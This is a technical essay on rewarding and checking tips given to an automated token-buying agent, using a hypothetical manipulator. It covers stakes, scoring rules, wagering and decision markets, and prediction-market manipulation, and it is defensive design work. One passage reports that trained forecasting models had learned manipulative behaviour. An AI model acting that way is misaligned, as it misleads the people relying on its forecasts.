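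With p at 60% and q at 30%, three honest users in ten lose $1,204 each and the other seven receive $516 each, so the lost stakes cover the rewards. But honest users only break even on average, which is a poor offer when they have a 30% chance of losing $1,204. If the fund wants them to come out $50 ahead per tip, it has to raise the reward. Dana can collect the larger reward too, so the stake has to rise as well, to $1,271 at p = 60% or $7,874 at p = 35%.

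At the break-even reward, users gain from staking only if they think their own chance of being slashed is below q, so those with doubtful tips don't recommend them. This is useful if the fund slashes users for bad advice. If it slashes them for any loss, it also deters users who have found a token with a 40% chance of doubling.

A G of $516 is small. If Dana can sell the fund $5,000 worth of a worthless token that cost her nothing, the stake has to be $11,667 at p = 60%, more than twice what the fund would spend on her tip. She might also gain in places the fund can't see. Each stake can back only one tip at a time, because if one $1,204 stake covered ten pump trades at once, Dana would gain $5,160 and could lose only $1,204.

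*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to prediction markets, where people bet on events and someone has to decide afterwards which side won. Its protocol uses the amount of money bet in a market to estimate how much an attacker could gain from a wrong decision. It accepts the market only if enough stake backs the decision to make cheating unprofitable. This would be harder for the fund, which would have to guess how many of each token its recommenders hold.

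### A stake depends on the judgement behind it

The denominator of the formula, p − q, is the difference between the rates at which the fund slashes bad tips and honest ones. If the two rates are equal, no stake deters anyone. At p = 35%, reducing q from 30% to 10% cuts the necessary stake by almost three quarters, even though the fund catches no more liars.

A bad slashing rule is worse than none. Suppose the fund slashes a stake if the token shows a loss at its quoted price. Dana's small pump trade shows a paper profit, so p is zero for her. With a stake of $1,204, she keeps the $516 from the trade and collects another $516 as a reward, paid for by honest users whose tips failed. Raising the stake makes this worse because the reward rises with it. With a stake of $7,224, her reward would be $3,096.

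The fund could value each token at what it would get by selling. Dana's trade would then show a loss of about 10%, and a rule that slashed stakes for losses of that size would catch it. But small tokens often lose 10% in a week for ordinary reasons, so q would rise as well.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

If the fund slashes the whole stake whenever a tip falls below the threshold, a user loses as much for a slightly disappointing tip as for a disastrous one. The fund could instead ask users for a probability, such as the chance that a token will be worth more in a week, and pay them according to how close the forecast was.

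For that it needs a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, so that honest reports pay best. If s is the score, b the forecaster's belief and r any other report, a rule is strictly proper when

expected s(b) > expected s(r), with both expectations worked out from b

Subtracting the squared error from 1 gives the quadratic or Brier score, 1 − (outcome − report)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

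b × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − b) × [1 − r²] = 1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals b. A small lie therefore loses little, but the loss grows quickly as the lie gets larger. Someone who believes 50% loses 0.01 by saying 60% and 0.16 by saying 90%.

But Dana also gains $516 if a false forecast persuades the agent to buy. If she thinks her token has a 5% chance of rising and reports 80%, she gives up 0.75², or 0.5625, of a point. For that loss to match her $516 gain, the fund would have to pay $917 per point. Anyone could then earn 0.75 points, or $688, per forecast by always reporting 50%, without knowing anything about the tokens, while an average honest tip earns the fund only $200.

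The fund can subtract $688 from every payment without changing anyone's incentives, but some users will then owe money. A user who gives a token an 80% chance of success owes $358 if it fails, and a stake ensures that the fund can collect. Dana could still exploit the scheme by creating tokens that are certain to fail, predicting that they will fail, and collecting $229 for each. With ten accounts, she could collect ten times as much. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that scoring each person independently protects against neither fake accounts nor an unbalanced budget.

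Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* studies experts who care about what the decision-maker does with their forecast. It concludes that they usually have an incentive to misreport, and examines payments that compensate them for their interest in the decision. To compensate Dana, the fund would have to know her G. The fund would also be paying her not to cheat, which might attract more people like her. Whether the fund buys a token also affects which forecasts it can score properly, and that problem needs separate treatment.

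### Betting against the other recommenders

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, found a way to reward forecasters that costs the organiser nothing. Everyone puts a stake into a common pot and makes a forecast. Once the outcome is known, each person receives

payout = stake × (1 + own score − average score)

where the scores run from 0 to 1, and the average counts each person's score in proportion to their stake. People who beat the average take money from people who fall below it. This is a weighted-score wagering mechanism. It would stop Dana from profiting on tokens built to fail, because everyone else would predict their failure too.

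Suppose nine honest members of the fund stake $100 each and score 0.8, while Dana stakes $100 and scores 0.2. The average is 0.74. Dana gets back 100 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.74) = $46, so she loses $54, and each honest member gains $6.

Dana can choose a larger stake, but her loss doesn't rise in proportion, because a larger stake also pulls the average towards her own score. With a stake of S she loses

0.6 × S × 900/(900 + S)

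which never exceeds $540. She can lose only to the other stakes, and those total $900. To lose $516 she would have to stake $19,350.

Dana wouldn't do that, since a much smaller stake may be enough to sway the agent. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to forecasts of about 45% and 89% for a token that then fails. If the agent weights forecasts by stake and buys when their average reaches 60%, she needs to stake only $467. She loses about $184 of it and still makes $332 overall. Requiring all ten people to stake the same amount would help, but each would have to stake $956 before Dana's penalty matched her gain.

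Penalties are mild in this mechanism because anyone who reports a probability other than 0% or 100% always gets part of their stake back. Lambert and colleagues suggest flipping a coin to choose between the quadratic score and a cruder one that gives 1 to everyone on the right side of 50% and 0 to everyone else. In the example, this raises Dana's average loss on a $100 stake from $54 to $72, and lowers the stake that would cost her $516 from $19,350 to $2,277. But an honest user who reports 55% for a token that fails also scores 0 half the time.

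Lambert and colleagues proved that their mechanism pays out exactly what it takes in, treats everyone alike, rewards honest forecasts, and gives nobody an advantage from splitting a stake among several accounts. It is also "normal", meaning that if one person's expected payout rises because they change their forecast, nobody else's expected payout does. They also proved that no essentially different formula has all five properties. As a result, nobody can more than double their money, so a user with only $50 to stake can gain at most another $50, however good their tip is.

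### Where wagering mechanisms fall short

If all ten members are honest and score 0.8, everyone gets exactly their stake back, so they gain nothing for tying up their money and doing research. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) deals with this by adding a payment from the client who wants the forecast, which participants share in proportion to stake times score. If the fund added $100 in the example with Dana, each honest member would receive another $10.81 and Dana another $2.70.

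People can also profit from others' disagreements. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that weighted-score wagering lets a participant guarantee a profit by forecasting within a certain range. For example, if two members stake $100 each and forecast 20% and 80%, a third who stakes $100 on 50% gains $6 whatever happens, without knowing anything about the token. If the fund weights forecasts by stake, this person also gets a third of the influence.

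Collusion causes a related problem. Lambert and colleagues argue that a group, like an individual, does best if all its members report truthfully. This holds if the members share the same belief, but *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) points out that members who disagree can do better by coordinating their reports. For example, two members who believe 20% and 80% score an average of 0.66 if they report honestly. If both report 50%, each scores 0.75 whatever happens. They gain at everyone else's expense, and the fund doesn't find out that one of them had a strong reason to buy.

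Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, identify two more weaknesses. The proof that honesty pays assumes that people don't change their minds when they see other people's forecasts. And anyone who expects to beat the average should stake as much as possible, while anyone who doesn't should stake nothing, so the size of a stake says little about how confident its owner is. Their version compares each participant with a baseline worked out only from the others, and charges for large stakes:

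profit = stake × (own score − baseline − c × stake)

The best stake for someone who expects to beat the baseline by an amount a is a/(2c). With c at 0.001 per dollar, an expected advantage of 0.1 justifies $50, and an advantage of 0.2 justifies $100. The organiser may have to cover a shortfall but can cap it in advance. When Luo and colleagues used language models as the forecasters on question-answering and forecasting benchmarks, the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods with central access to the models' internal data.

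That design stops forecasters from exaggerating their confidence to win influence or rewards from the mechanism. The theory assumes they care only about the payout on each question, so it doesn't cover someone who is willing to lose $184 on a question to make $516 elsewhere.

### Splitting a stake, and the advantage of the rich

If influence depends on money, the fund has to choose how. Suppose Dana has $100 to stake and can open as many accounts as she likes:

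| Influence is proportional to | One account with $100 | 100 accounts with $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of the stake | 10 | 100 |
| The stake | 100 | 100 |
| The square of the stake | 10,000 | 100 |

If influence grows with the square root of the stake, someone with 100 times as much money gets only ten times the influence from one account, which seems fairer, but Dana can get the full 100 times by splitting her stake equally among 100 accounts. If influence grows with the square of the stake, splitting reduces her influence, but ten strangers who combine equal stakes in one account multiply their joint influence by ten. More generally, if a stake S gives influence proportional to S^k, dividing it equally among n accounts multiplies the total influence by n^(1−k), so the number of accounts is irrelevant only when k = 1.

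Splitting a stake among several accounts also leaves the total payout unchanged. If Dana splits her losing $100 stake equally among ten accounts, each loses $5.40, and she still loses $54 in total. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that a mechanism of this kind based on the Brier score is essentially the only one that is anonymous, proportional, proof against fake accounts and homogeneous.

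However, giving members influence in proportion to their stakes favours the rich. If 99 members stake $100 each and one stakes $10,000, that one person has slightly more influence than all the others combined. A developer with valuable news may have only $300 in savings, while a token's founder can easily stake $10,000 to get the fund to buy some of the founder's tokens. A fund that has checked everyone's identity could base influence on the square root of each stake, because its members couldn't split their money across extra accounts. It would still have to watch for members who lend friends money to stake for them.

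Wealth can be a reasonable basis for influence if people earned it by forecasting. Luo and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which everyone reports honestly and stakes everything they have won so far. Each person's influence then changes exactly as it does under multiplicative weights, so their balance serves as their track record. This equivalence no longer holds if someone brings in money from elsewhere.

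Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, runs the best-known scheme of this type. Outside data scientists submit stock-market forecasts and stake the company's own cryptocurrency on them. Numerai gives more weight to forecasts with larger stakes, pays participants whose forecasts score well, and destroys part of the stake when a forecast scores badly. Numerai resembles the example fund, but it disguises the data in its main competition so that participants don't know which company they are forecasting. That would make it hard for them to profit by pushing a particular share, which keeps G close to zero. Numerai is therefore good evidence that people will stake money on forecasts, but weak evidence that stakes would stop Dana, who knows which token she is recommending.

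### Do manipulators make a market less accurate?

The fund could go further and let its members bet against one another in a prediction market, then use the price as its forecast. To raise the forecast, Dana would have to push the price up with her own money. Economists disagree about how much harm she would do.

In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran a laboratory experiment in which people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount that it wouldn't pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus for a high market price, and they bid more. The other traders knew that manipulators were present and adjusted their trading, and prices remained about as accurate as they were without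 the bonus.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make market prices more accurate. In their model, the manipulator loses money by pushing the price towards a target that other traders don't know. Well-informed traders can profit by trading against the manipulator, which gives them a reason to look for more information. If traders can guess the average target, they allow for it, and it has no effect on the price. The less predictable the target, the more traders can gain from being well informed, and average accuracy can rise.

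The argument holds only if informed traders have enough money and a way to bet against the manipulator. In a chat where users can only recommend purchases, someone who knows Dana is lying earns nothing by saying so. A wagering mechanism would reward that person for a low forecast. But if only Dana knows who owns the supply of a small token, nobody else has the information that would make them bet against her.

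Other experiments are less encouraging. Deck, Lin and Porter reported in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that well-funded participants whose only aim was manipulation could stop a laboratory market from producing informative prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers who relied on market prices made too little use of the information in them when manipulators were in the market. The managers also made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, even if there was no manipulator. A developer who tells the fund's agent to be suspicious of staked advice could cause the same loss, which would appear as a lower H.

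### What happened when researchers moved 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment outside the laboratory on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at the time. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets, each with at least ten traders, to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. The bets were not based on any information, so other traders in an efficient market should have reversed their effect.

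| Time after the bets | Gap between the raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. In an earlier racetrack experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect of large random bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, although he cancelled his bets before the race.

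Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that other traders push the price back but also learn from it. Someone who sees a market rise to 55% may conclude that another trader has new information, and raise their own estimate. In the researchers' simulations, a price that moved from 50% to 55% recovered only about 40% of the way, even when traders learned nothing from it, because cautious traders limited their bets. When traders based their beliefs entirely on the price, it didn't recover at all.

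Prices recovered by 33% in a week in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. Having another source of forecasts also seemed to help. Prices recovered by 47% in a week if the same question appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, compared with 23% for other questions, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so markets with more traders may resist manipulation for some other reason.

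The second experiment repeated the first on 110 markets that used a currency worth about a dollar per unit, but moved prices by 4 points. The gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank over the following six days, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, but the raised prices stayed higher every day. The average bet cost $15.72, and the largest cost $175.

These were small markets, and moving a large one would cost far more. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect their results understate the danger, because they made only one bet in each market and a real manipulator could keep betting. But very large bets might look suspicious and move people's beliefs less.

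When the agent reads the price matters more to the fund than how long the effect lasts. If the agent buys a token once the market's forecast reaches 60%, and the forecast is at 57%, Dana may need only about $16 to trigger a $5,000 purchase, even if the forecast falls back to 57% the next day. The agent could use the average price over a week instead of the latest one, but Dana could then spend more to hold the price up, and the developer's urgent news would take longer to have any effect.

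### When the judges have money on the result

In March 2025, a dispute on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, showed what happens when the judgement that decides who wins the stakes fails. The market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April, and had about $7 million in trading volume. According to CoinDesk (2025), the price of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although nobody had announced an official agreement. Each "yes" share bought for 9 cents paid out a dollar.

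Polymarket leaves such decisions to UMA, a separate system with its own token. Anyone could propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond. The proposal stood unless somebody challenged it, in which case holders of UMA's token voted in proportion to the tokens they held. Someone proposed "yes" for the Ukraine market too early, somebody else challenged it, and the voters accepted it anyway. Many users suspected a "whale", a holder with a very large number of tokens. Liu and colleagues treat the case as a security failure, since public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. They add that a system in which the vote is final has no independent check if someone manipulates the vote.

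UMA's voters also had stakes, but they were fined for voting with the minority, whether or not they were right. The design assumes that voters will agree on the truth because it is the most obvious answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, compares this to a beauty contest in which judges win by guessing what the other judges will say. If a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early on, voting for the truth becomes risky. A manipulator who controls the majority is never fined (p is zero), while honest voters are likely to be (q is high), so larger stakes increase the penalty for voting honestly.

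According to the survey, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. A successful attack might also lower the token's price, according to the survey, which would make the next attack cheaper.

A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of votes, reported in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, later found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a bet on the market they were judging. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that someone voted dishonestly, and some of the questions were ambiguous. Polymarket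 says that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote.

One voter who admitted to betting on disputes he helped decide said that his bets gave him a reason to find the right answer, whereas voters with no money at risk spent five minutes at most on research. He has a point that betting encourages research, but his bet gives him just as strong a reason to vote for the side he has already backed. The fund would face the same choice between informed and disinterested voters if its members voted on which stakes to slash, because the people who know a token best often own it.

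The disputes have grown since then. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported an argument over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. UMA's newer contract lets whoever sets up a market restrict proposals to approved accounts, according to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026). This should reduce careless mistakes, since more than half of the challenges Liu and colleagues studied came from proposals made before the specified time, but it does not change the voting.

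Liu and colleagues would keep the vote for routine cases and let anyone who posts a bond appeal to a more trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the protocol takes stakes from those who voted for the wrong outcome and uses them to compensate those who lost out. Voters also need to be paid enough to check the evidence. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, 99% of the markets the protocol accepted needed rewards of at most about $120 each under the baseline assumptions, and less than $500 when checking was expensive.

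In the example fund, a dispute over a slashing costs $120, more than half of what an average honest tip earns, so the fund can afford this system only if disputes are rare. If members disputed one tip in twenty, the cost would average $6 per tip. The fund would also need a reviewer whom everyone trusts. The obvious candidate is its operator, who would then have to judge memecoin tips that the agent was supposed to handle.

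## Rewarding advice when only the chosen action is observed

An agent sees only the result of the action it takes, so even a reviewer whom everyone trusts can't judge how the alternative would have turned out. If a shop's agent stocks a new lemonade instead of an iced tea, it learns how the lemonade sold, but not how the iced tea would have sold. If an adviser forecast sales of both drinks, the agent can check only the lemonade forecast. Since the advice also influences which drink the agent stocks, the adviser can steer it away from a choice that would show their forecast was wrong.

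The problem is milder for tokens, because the fund can look up the price of a token it didn't buy. But that price doesn't reflect the effect the fund's purchase would have had, so in a small pool it is a poor estimate of what buying would have earned.

### How a sound score can reward bad advice

Suppose the fund can back one of two projects, A or B, and asks an adviser how likely each is to succeed. It backs the one with the higher forecast, then charges the adviser a penalty equal to the squared error, which is a proper scoring rule. The adviser believes A has a 50% chance and B a 10% chance, and gains nothing else from the fund's choice.

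If the adviser tells the truth, the fund backs A. The forecast is off by 0.5 whether A succeeds or fails, so the penalty is 0.25. If the adviser instead puts A at 5%, the fund backs B. The forecast for B is honest, and its expected penalty is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

The adviser pays no penalty for lying about A, because the fund never finds out how A would have done. If a success earns the fund $2,000, a failure loses it $100, and the penalty is $100 per point, the lie saves the adviser $16 and costs the fund $840 on average.

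Exaggerating B's chances wouldn't work as well as understating A's. To beat an honest 50% for A, the adviser would have to put B above 50%, and the fund would score that forecast. The expected penalty would be slightly more than 0.25, which would cancel the saving.

Trust scores have the same weakness if the agent updates them only after a purchase. Dana can talk the agent out of buying a good token that a rival recommended, and the rival never gets credit for the recommendation.

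### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. An organiser runs one prediction market for each possible action, takes the action with the best forecast, and cancels all bets in the other markets.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an adviser gains by lying. A company's prediction markets put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar energy and 2/5 for wind. The last adviser to take part agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar bets, so she earns nothing for her warning about solar. If she gives the same estimate for solar but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for having lowered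 solar's estimate.

Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyse the problem formally, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They considered a single adviser and an agent that always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that no score that treats success and failure alike can guarantee that the agent learns which action is best. But if there are only two outcomes, good and bad, a score that favours the good one can get the adviser to reveal the best action and forecast it honestly, though the forecasts for the other actions may still be false. This result doesn't extend to a market in which several advisers revise one another's forecasts.

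Later researchers avoided the result by changing one of its conditions. They let the agent choose at random, tied the adviser's pay to success, or added a second adviser.

### Random choice as the price of honesty

The remedy that Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* is to give every action some chance of being the one the agent takes, and to divide the score by that chance:

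payment = ordinary score ÷ probability of the action taken

If the agent takes the better-looking project 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, a score on the 5% project is multiplied by 20. The multiplier offsets the small chance of selection, so the adviser's expected penalty is the same as if the fund had tried both projects. In the example, the average penalty for a truthful report is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 points. Reporting A's chance of success as 5% raises the average penalty to 0.54, however rarely the agent then picks A.

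Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for correspondingly more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. They also proved that such a market needs this randomness to create a strict incentive for honesty about every action, since nobody has a reason to be accurate about an action the agent will never take.

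The agent can make the bad choices rarer, but only by making the payments larger:

| Chance of backing the worse project | Average cost to the fund per decision | Score multiplier | Largest penalty at $100 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $168 | 5 | $500 |
| 5% | $42 | 20 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $8.40 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.84 | 1,000 | $100,000 |

The theory assumes that advisers care only about their average payment. Most people would not treat a 1% chance of owing $10,000 as a $100 expense, and someone with $300 in savings couldn't pay the $10,000.

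If the fund pays rewards instead of charging penalties, it bears the risk itself. Chen and colleagues show how to fit the scheme to a budget. The lowest probability the fund can afford to give each action is that action's largest payment before scaling, divided by the budget. With a $100 payment and a $2,000 budget, that minimum is 5%. The agent can then choose the favourite of two projects with up to 95% probability, but with 20 projects the minimums add up to 100%, so it has to choose entirely at random.

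It is also hard to believe that anyone would follow the scheme. A manager using it to choose between two programmers would sometimes have to hire the one she expected to be slower, which the researchers call "simply not credible behavior". A software agent might be more believable, because its developer can publish the code that makes the draw, as long as the operator can't override the result.

Dana is a more serious problem for the fund, because Chen and colleagues' model does not include outside gains. If every recommended token keeps a 1% chance of being bought, Dana can recommend 50 worthless tokens, and the fund will buy one of them about half the time, even if she honestly forecasts that they will fail. The fund would have to screen the tokens before the draw, using something other than the forecasts.

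Other work makes such markets easier to run. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version in which people trade securities instead of submitting forecasts, with the same expected payoffs. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the organiser's risk to a third party, who would presumably charge for it. Both approaches still require taking bad actions occasionally.

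### Payments for advisers with an interest in the decision

Boutilier starts from the outside gain instead. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. The mayor can restore honesty with the payment

payment = proper score − adviser's own gain from the decision

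When she books the hall, the kickback and the deduction cancel, so the forecaster receives an ordinary score. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

In the fund, Dana would receive a score for her forecast, minus $516 whenever the agent bought her token. This costs the fund little if she has to take part. But if she can decline and thinks the agent might buy the token anyway, she does better by staying silent. To ensure she never prefers silence, the fund may have to pay her as much as the decision is worth to her, so up to $516 for a forecast that persuades the agent not to buy. Boutilier recommends consulting people whose interests match the decision-maker's, or whose interest is small compared with what is at stake.

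The fund also has to know the $516. Boutilier shows that if it knows Dana's gain from each decision only to within a range of width δ, she may profit from lying, but by no more than 2δ, or δ if the fund always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. A penalty of K dollars times the squared error limits how far she will shift her forecast. Being off by d costs her an extra K × d², so she won't shift it by more than √(δ/K). If δ is $200, keeping her within 10 percentage points of the truth takes a K of $20,000.

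A small shift does limited harm because it changes the decision only when the fund was nearly indifferent. But Dana can hide her tokens in other wallets, so the range might run from nothing to several thousand dollars. The fund could keep its decision rule secret, which Boutilier says would weaken the temptation without removing it. An agent that runs on open-source code can't easily hide its rule.

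In Boutilier's example, the mayor learns whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, so his model has no alternatives whose results go unobserved. An agent could in principle combine his method with random choice by dividing the score by the probability of choosing the action, then subtracting the adviser's gain, G. The agent would have to know G and accept the bad actions that random choice sometimes selects.

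### A share of the result

An adviser who is rewarded when the project succeeds has a reason to care which project the agent picks. In the example with A and B, giving the adviser one point for a success, minus the squared-error penalty, is enough to make honesty the better choice. The truth leads the agent to pick A, for an expected score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while the lie leads it to pick B, for 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. With a smaller bonus, a project that is certain to fail could still give the adviser a higher expected score than one that might succeed.

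Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from some degenerate cases, every rule that reliably produces the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome. The price of a share can rise with the number bought but must not depend on the recommended action. The bonus rule is one such rule. Suppose a share pays one point if the project succeeds, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by half a point per share. An adviser who gives A a 50% chance buys until the price reaches 0.5, which is one share. That share costs 0.25 in total and is worth 0.5 on average, leaving an expected profit of 0.25, the same as before. The agent can also infer from the number of shares bought how good the adviser thinks the project is.

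The agent never has to take an action it thinks is bad, but it learns less from the adviser. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that it can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and how much that action is worth on average. Suppose the adviser knows that a token has a 52% chance of doubling and a 48% chance of becoming worthless. The fund can reward the adviser for reporting the average gain of 4%, but not for reporting the 48% risk, which a fund that could go bankrupt needs to know. Rewarding accuracy about anything beyond the best action and its average value would again favour predictable projects.

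The agent also needs to measure the outcome as a number. A fund can use its profit, but a coding agent would find it hard to put a number on the value of a faster library.

With several advisers, the proof generally rules out letting anyone profit from the project's failure, so nobody can bet against it. This removes the traders who, in a prediction market, would correct a manipulator's price. The agent also can't reward advisers according to how much they changed its mind. Someone whose information turns out to be useless still expects a reward, which would encourage people to create Sybil identities if accounts were free.

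Oesterheld and Conitzer, like Chen and colleagues, assume that advisers care only about their payment. Dana can also profit from the trade she recommends. She can give an honest tip that earns the fund $200 or recommend a pump trade that moves $516 from the fund to her. Giving her a share of the fund's gains and losses makes the honest tip more attractive only if that share exceeds 516/716, or 72%. Even a share that large works only if the fund values its tokens at what it could sell them for.

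### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, keeps the ordinary accuracy score and lets the agent always take the best-looking action, but scores two or more advisers against each other:

score = own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others

The scores always add up to zero, as the profits and losses did in Lambert and colleagues' common pot. An adviser no longer gains by steering the agent to a more predictable project, because that makes forecasting easier for the rivals by the same amount.

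Suppose two advisers know that project A has a 50% chance of success and project B a 10% chance, and the agent uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If both advisers are honest, the agent picks A and each scores zero. If one of them forecasts 5% for A, the agent still picks A, and the liar expects to lose 0.2 points to the other. If both forecast 5% for A, the agent picks B and they score zero again, but either could expect to gain 0.2 points by telling the truth instead. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the agent takes the action it most prefers, and that only zero-sum scoring achieves this. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's method, zero-sum scoring doesn't require the agent to put a value on each outcome.

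Hudson's main results assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities, but Dana is dangerous because she knows things about her token that the others don't. If one person controls all the accounts, their scores cancel out, so lying doesn't lower that person's total score. A single liar can mislead an agent that relies on the most favourable forecast.

Suppose Dana's token has a 5% chance of success and the best alternative has 50%. She needs to claim only 51%, and if the other advisers know the truth, she expects to lose 0.46², or about 0.21 points. For that loss to outweigh her $516, each point must be worth about $2,440. An honest member who is wrong by 30 percentage points would then lose about $220 to better-informed rivals, which is more than the fund earns from an average tip.

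Hudson also shows that averaging the forecasts works with two advisers. With more than two, it works if the advisers can coordinate to expose a liar, but being able to coordinate would also help a group of manipulators with outside gains.

In Hudson's experiments in a simple artificial environment, training models on the zero-sum score made their forecasts more accurate and improved the resulting decisions. It could also remove manipulative behaviour that the models had already learned. This makes the method more promising for a developer who trains several forecasting models than for a fund that takes tips from strangers, because the developer knows that the models are separate and that none of them owns tokens.

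## Checking recommendations against independent data

To design a payment that keeps Dana honest, the fund has to know what she could gain elsewhere, but it can check her claim about an exchange listing without knowing her motives.

### What a check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the agent's belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the tip is honest ÷ chance of it if the tip is manipulative)

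The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the tip more credible, a ratio below 1 makes it less credible, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose one in ten of the listing tips that reach the example fund is manipulative, so the odds that a tip is honest are 9 to 1. The exchange's page confirms 90% of honest tips and misses the rest because the exchange sometimes updates it late. It also mistakenly confirms 1% of manipulative tips.

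| Evidence | Chance if honest | Chance if manipulative | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the tip is honest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange's page confirms the listing | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99.9% |
| The exchange's page doesn't mention it | 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 48% |
| Dana sends a screenshot of the page | 90% | 90% | 1 | 90% |

The fund needs odds of at least 25 to 1 before it buys, because a worthless token costs as much as 25 average honest tips earn. At 9 to 1, it would lose $320 per tip on average by following everyone, so without a check it should ignore these tips. If it buys only when the page confirms the listing, it makes

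0.9 × 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $157 per tip

so the check is worth $157 each time. The screenshot is worth nothing, since Dana can make one in a few minutes whether or not the listing exists.

The 1% depends on both the page's accuracy and what manipulators do. If Dana switches to selective truths, recommending only tokens that the exchange really will list, the page confirms her tips as often as anyone else's, and the ratio falls to 1.

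### What makes evidence independent

Independent data is data that the user making a recommendation can't control. If a user can produce a piece of evidence at will, she will produce it whenever she lies, so the agent is as likely to see it with a bad recommendation as with a good one and can't use it to tell them apart.

Users can manipulate most evidence, but at some cost. Dana can't edit the exchange's page, but she can buy favourable reviews or trade a token to move its price. A check that costs $600 to fake protects the fund against her $516 pump trade, but not against someone who stands to make $5,000.

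Pieces of evidence must also be independent of one another for the agent to multiply their likelihood ratios. Three news articles with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64 if three reporters looked into the token separately. If the reporters all rewrote the same press release, the combined ratio is about 4, or 1 if Dana wrote the release.

Dana can also mislead the agent without forging anything, by choosing which evidence it sees. If twenty people have written about a token, one of them probably liked it, and she can send the agent that person's article. The agent should therefore decide where to look before it opens her links.

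### Finding the good items when most raters lie

For most tokens, no official page can show whether a recommendation is sound, and the best evidence the fund can get may be its other members' ratings. Taking the median of those ratings works only if most of the members are honest. Suppose 11 members rate a token from 0 to 1, and the honest ones all rate it near 0.2. If five manipulators give it a 1, the median is still an honest rating, but if six do, the median is 1. A majority vote fails at the same point. The fund can't count on an honest majority when one person can open dozens of accounts.

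Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a manager can do without an honest majority by rating a small number of items personally. One of the uses they had in mind was peer grading on online courses, where students might collude to raise their marks. The simplest version of their model works like this:

- There are n raters and n items, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1.
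- At least a share α of the raters are reliable. The others can submit any ratings they like, work together, and know exactly how the reliable raters behave.
- Each rater rates up to k items, which the manager assigns at random.
- The manager doesn't know who is reliable, and rates k₀ items.
- The manager wants to find the best share β of the items, and accepts a selection whose average quality is up to ε lower.

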